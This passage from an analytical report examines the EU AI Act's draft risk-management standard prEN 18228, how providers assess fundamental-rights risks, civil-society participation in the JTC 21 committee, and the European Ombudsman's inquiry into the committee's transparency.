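They criticise the EU for missing the chance to define acceptable levels of risk centrally, yet they reject the idea that percentages can express respect for a right. Both claims can hold only if the central rules are mostly non-numerical. A legislature could, for example, list uses in which no residual risk to a right is acceptable, which is close to what Orwat and colleagues propose where human dignity is at stake. The Act's bans on certain practices already do this, but they don't help decide which risks are acceptable in the high-risk systems that remain legal.

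Both approaches can be tested against the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, which calls for requirements that are objectively verifiable and leave no room for arbitrary choices. A fixed threshold is easy to verify, but the number would be arbitrary unless the committee could justify it for every use. With a pure process standard, an assessor can verify that the provider wrote down its criteria before testing and that management approved the policy. But the provider then makes the arbitrary choice instead of the committee, so one maker of fraud software could tolerate 100 wrong flags and a competitor 1,000, and both could pass.

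A better standard would specify what the provider has to justify without setting the acceptable level of risk. It could require the provider to report errors separately for each affected group, name the less intrusive designs it considered and explain why it rejected them, record whom it consulted, and exclude any interference with an absolute right. An assessor can check each of these. The draft addresses the checklist well if clause 4.4 contains requirements of this kind, but not if they appear only in Annex C.

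### How providers assess rights today

The criteria providers set also depend on whether they recognise the rights at stake. FRA's study is the best evidence on this. It draws on 38 semi-structured interviews held between summer 2024 and early 2025 in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with experts. The interviews covered AI systems used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Eighteen members of the public also gave their views in interviews or small focus groups.

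None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Nobody working on employment systems mentioned the right to engage in work, nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social security.

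A provider can overlook a risk to a right. For example, a company developing software to detect asylum seekers' dialects told FRA that it saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later acknowledged that the software's output might influence the asylum decision. An expert warned that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

The sample was small, with only one provider in law enforcement, and FRA does not treat it as representative. Interviewees were anonymous, so readers cannot compare their answers with their systems. The interviews took place before the high-risk duties applied and before a finished draft of the standard existed. They therefore show that providers had little practice, not that they could not learn. Many of them asked for templates, training and guidance on measuring bias.

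This is still awkward for a standard that leaves providers to set the criteria. A company that has not considered the right to social security will not set a criterion for it, and following a sound process will not correct the omission. The catalogue of risks could have reduced this problem, and delaying it probably did more harm than one would guess from the working group's timetable.

FRA recommends that anyone assessing an AI system finish by asking whether the interference with a right is necessary and whether the risks are proportionate to the benefits, compared with other ways of reaching the same goal, including ways without AI. Providers would therefore apply the proportionality test themselves instead of leaving it to the courts, with independent oversight to check the result.

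### An invented example: 1,000 flagged claimants

Suppose the fraud system scans the bank transactions of 100,000 benefit claimants and flags 1,000 of them, 700 wrongly. Its provider has adopted the criterion "no worse than caseworkers". Previously, caseworkers read the claim forms and flagged 2,000 people, 1,300 of them wrongly. All figures are invented.

| Measure | System | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
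| Claimants flagged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 700 | 1,300 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all claimants | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 70% | 65% |
| Fraud cases found | 300 | 700 |

The system meets the criterion if the provider counts wrongly flagged people, but fails if the provider uses the share of flags that are wrong. A provider free to choose the measure after seeing the results could therefore always pass, even though the criterion looks objective and an assessor could verify it.

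The comparison also depends on the caseworkers' record being an acceptable standard, although their decisions may have been unlawful. And, like the overall error rate in the hiring example, it doesn't show how the errors are distributed among groups. Suppose 20,000 of the claimants were born abroad and received 420 of the 700 wrong flags. Then 2.1% of them were wrongly flagged, six times the 0.35% rate for everyone else.

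Under the proportionality test, preventing fraud is a legitimate aim. The system is also suitable for that aim, because if 2% of claimants commit fraud, 1,000 random checks would find about 20 cases, while the system finds 300.

Necessity is harder to show. The system interferes with the privacy of all 100,000 claimants, including the 99,000 it never flags, and an error rate does not measure that interference. The caseworkers used less personal data and found more than twice as much fraud, though they put 600 more innocent people under suspicion. The benefits office would have to explain why neither the old method nor a system limited to the claim forms would be enough.

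Whether the interference is excessive depends largely on what happens after a claim is flagged. If a caseworker first compares the claim with records the office already holds, many of the 700 people may never hear about it. If payments stop automatically, all 700 lose money they may need for rent. A court could well accept the first arrangement and reject the second, even though the error rate is the same.

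The provider cannot answer all of this alone, because it does not run the office and may not know whether national law permits the office to scan bank transactions. But it can test a version that uses only the claim forms, publish error rates for each group, and restrict the intended purpose to offices where a caseworker checks every flag before a payment stops. A provider could write these conditions into its acceptability criteria, and they would protect claimants better than a comparison with caseworkers would.

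## Consumer groups, trade unions and rights organisations in the drafting

A provider must write such conditions into its criteria only if prEN 18228 requires it. JTC 21 decides what the draft requires, and national standards bodies hold the votes. The EU funds four organisations under its standardisation law (Regulation 1025/2012) to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. They can attend meetings and comment on drafts but cannot vote.

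ANEC represents consumers and ETUC represents workers. Small Business Standards convenes Working Group 2, and the environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors the work. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in a February 2026 reply that yearly grants averaged €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, for standards work in all fields. A few other groups also take part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies.

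Some of these groups' demands would leave questions about rights to lawmakers and courts instead of standards, while others would strengthen the protection of rights in the standard itself. ANEC and ETUC have made both kinds of demand. These are less inconsistent than they seem, because the legislature has already given the work to a committee, and a group that doesn't take part cannot improve the text.

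### What the groups wanted the law to settle

ANEC's *The role of standards in meeting consumer needs and expectations of AI* responded to the Commission's original proposal for the Act. ANEC then joined the European Disability Forum and EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, in a paper on the same proposal. That paper, EDRi's *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, quotes ANEC's warning about regulation by private bodies and "a serious lack of democratic accountability".

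The three organisations accepted standards on technical performance, documentation and processes but opposed standards that interpret fundamental rights. They gave the example of the proposal's duty to examine data for possible biases. The proposal did not define bias, so a standards committee would have had to decide which differences between groups count as bias.

EDRi and its partners wanted the Act itself to do more to settle the "legal and political elements" of risk management under Article 9. The legislature did not do this for acceptable risk.

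The groups wanted to delete Article 42(1), under which a system trained and tested on data from its intended setting is presumed to meet one of the AI Act's data requirements. They would have kept the general presumption of conformity for systems that follow harmonised standards, but limited what those standards may cover. For rights, this would have had much the same effect as abolishing the general presumption, because it applies only to requirements that a standard covers. The legislature kept both presumptions. It partly accepted the groups' demand for impact assessments by organisations that use AI systems, which became Article 27.

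BEUC, the umbrella group of national consumer organisations, and ANEC proposed a general rule for harmonised standards in *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024). Their proposal would amend Regulation 1025/2012 so that these standards could not define or legally interpret ethical values and Charter rights. The standards also could not address religion, ideology or questions for employers and trade unions to settle.

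The two groups took inspiration from a German standard on the principles of standardisation. They also wanted an independent board to check, before the Commission proposes a law, that the law's requirements are precise enough for a committee to work from. A recital of the regulation already calls for such precision, but recitals are not legally binding.

Most of prEN 18228 could stay under this rule, because a committee can prescribe the order of risk measures or the contents of a test report without interpreting the Charter. The definitions of absolute and qualified rights would be harder to keep, and so would Annex C, which deals with the scope, strength and character of rights. But providers interviewed by the EU's fundamental rights agency had little practice in assessing rights, and removing Annex C would leave them with even less guidance unless a public body wrote some.

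### Working on the text

Workers have a direct interest in the draft because the Act classes many systems used in recruitment and management as high-risk. According to CEN and CENELEC, ETUC's task force on AI standards met on 13 June 2025 to review the risk management and quality management drafts and sent its comments to Working Group 2. Its stated aim was for the standards to reflect workers' needs and contain strong safeguards.

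Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC in standardisation, spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, for its *Bias baked in* (2025). Giorgi said that decisions about fundamental rights cannot go to private organisations, but that standards should benefit rights. When a system's decision appears discriminatory, Giorgi wanted to know what the standard requires, who gets the data, whether anyone writes a report and who reads it. A committee could turn these questions into requirements without deciding how much discrimination is acceptable. For the ranking software, it could require the provider to supply rejection rates for men and women in a form that a works council can use.

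ANEC has tried to bring more consumer advocates into the work. Its *Ongoing and past projects* describes a task force of nine experts from eight countries, funded by the European AI & Society Fund, that first met in April 2025. In October 2025 ANEC trained civil society groups on fundamental rights and the AI standards. The project also produced a checklist of rights for groups to use when they comment on drafts at public enquiry.

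ANEC's 2025 factsheet *How can standards help consumers trust AI?* says that consumers need "clear and measurable requirements" from the standards. It also points out that the effects of AI depend on who uses it, for what purpose and in what context, so applying rights requires wider decisions. These two points conflict if "measurable" means setting a permitted level of bias, but not if it means requiring providers to disclose figures.

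ANEC also commented on the change of scope of prEN 18228, which removed vulnerable people and the methods for judging whether measures are sufficient. ANEC's *List of comments 2026* (2026) gives only the comment's title, so it does not show whether ANEC objected. The list also shows how widely ANEC has to spread its staff, with seven entries on digital matters in the first half of the year and 29 on child safety, including water slides, football goals and duvets for cots.

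### Expertise and mandate

In *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that EU policymakers appeared to rely on technical standards for the detailed guidance that providers need to protect fundamental rights, yet standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights. Galvagna wrote in March 2023, before the Commission had made its first request for AI standards and a year before work on prEN 18228 began. The paper is therefore evidence about the institutions but not about how well they handled this draft.

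The two doubts need different remedies. A committee can acquire expertise by recruiting people who have it. The Commission asked for this in its standardisation request, and in its answers to Corporate Europe Observatory it accepted that rights might appear as a new challenge for product safety law (European Commission, 2025). In 2026 the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) signed a memorandum of understanding with CEN and CENELEC, and will contribute its research findings and legal expertise to JTC 21. This is probably the most useful step so far towards better rights content, but it came late for prEN 18228, because Working Group 2 had completed its text in December 2025. The agency's announcement mentions no power to approve or block a standard.

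An expert on discrimination law can explain to engineers how courts have applied the Charter, but no voter or parliament has authorised that expert to settle what the courts have left open. This would matter little in an ordinary voluntary standard, because companies could ignore it. But a harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, so the committee's reading of a right affects people who had no say in it. The lack of authority is a stronger objection to provisions that interpret rights than to provisions that require providers to test, record and disclose.

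### Two counts of the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143 people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of the committee and adding some names from other online sources.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
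| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. In January 2025 the Commission agreed that industry still held the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards.

A year later the European Commission reported the opposite, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads, had sent to members in March 2025.

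Neither count covers the whole committee. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people found in the search were members, the search missed 57. Corporations and consultancies would then make up 39% of the committee if none of the 57 came from them, and 68% if all did. Consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work online, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in who mentions it.

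The questionnaire reached members directly, so it could include people with no online profile. But members chose whether to answer and described their own interests, and those who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to reply. Outsiders cannot check the results because they are on a platform that requires a login.

The two results may differ mainly because of the consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with industry because they need not disclose their clients, but some may have called themselves independent in a questionnaire. Moving all 24 consultants out of the industry group would reduce its share to 38%, giving both counts a non-industry majority.

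Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, about 13 people, which is no more than civil society had. The argument that large technology companies dominate therefore rests on their resources and their presence in the national standards bodies, which hold the votes. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 30 industry members among the 52 on the Dutch AI committee and only two civil society members among the 89 on the British one. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the agreed national position.

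The strongest claims about coordination come from anonymous interviewees. One said that people from seven countries had made the same point in a meeting and later turned out to have the same line manager. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee at the time, said on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, and that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

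But industry did not always get its way. An expert who worked on both the European and international standards said that the ISO definition of risk would have let companies weigh profit against human rights. The drafters of prEN 18228 did not adopt that definition. Public sources do not show who pressed for the later cuts to the standard's scope.

### The dispute over speed

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, that argument over international standards also delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected large technology companies of stalling on purpose, but offered no documents to support this. The Commission, worried about the delays, urged CEN and CENELEC to act. In October 2025 the two organisations allowed the late AI standards to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry.

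The argument for the faster procedure is that providers need the standards before the high-risk duties apply. Small companies have the most to lose from a delay because they have the fewest resources to work out compliance on their own. Rights organisations also have an interest in timely standards if each provider would otherwise invent its own method.

Skipping the formal vote on prEN 18228 would be a substantial loss for organisations that can comment but not vote, because the draft's most disputed clauses concern rights. In a normal procedure, these organisations can comment on the draft at enquiry, then check whether the final text takes their comments into account before national bodies vote on it. ANEC uses both stages. In January 2026 it disagreed with the final text of a standard for reclined cradles and infant swings, abstained, and on the same day supported holding a second formal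 vote. If prEN 18228 passes its enquiry, the committee can still change the text in response to comments, but it need not hold a later vote at which ANEC or ETUC could ask national bodies to reject the result.

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, drew a different conclusion from the delay. In the university's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, she called on the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, known as common specifications, after a more open and participatory process. Putting a public institution in charge would answer much of the objection about authority. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to issue common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

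### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. In July, while that request was pending, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. In August the Commission answered the May request, saying that its digital department did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

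The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law.

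The European Ombudsman opened the inquiry in September 2025 with questions that centred on the first judgment. The Ombudsman pointed out that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and verify each standard before citing it. Yet in January the Commission had denied responsibility for the content of the bodies' standards "or the way in which they produce it".

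In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and described how it does so. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fit together. The Commission will do the final review itself, without the outside consultants it has used for other standards. After a standard is cited, the Parliament or a member state can still file a formal objection.

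These checks compare a standard with the Act. Where the Act does not specify something, such as the acceptable level of risk to a right, the reviewers have little to compare the standard with. The Commission also considers that it is not allowed to interfere in a standard's technical content once the standard meets the legal conditions.

The Commission rejected the demand for rules like those for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same requirement in standardisation would exclude the companies that make AI systems and know most about them. This is a good reason not to copy the ban on conflicts, but it hardly justifies keeping affiliations secret, since companies' experts could still take part if the public knew who employed them. The Commission also said that disclosure might affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC,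 but that model depends on selling standards, not information about who drafts them.

The Commission argued that the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment applies only to standards already cited in the Official Journal. In its view, the judgment creates no public interest in releasing drafts, minutes and agendas, because these have no legal effect. On that reading, people would get free access to prEN 18228 only once they could no longer influence it, unless national bodies offered free access during the enquiry.

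In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness. Meanwhile, outsiders rely on what participants choose to report. For example, ETUC announced JTC 21's November plenary in Copenhagen in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) and promised an account of the discussions.

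The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. These do not bind the Commission, and they came two weeks after the German comment period on prEN 18228 had closed.
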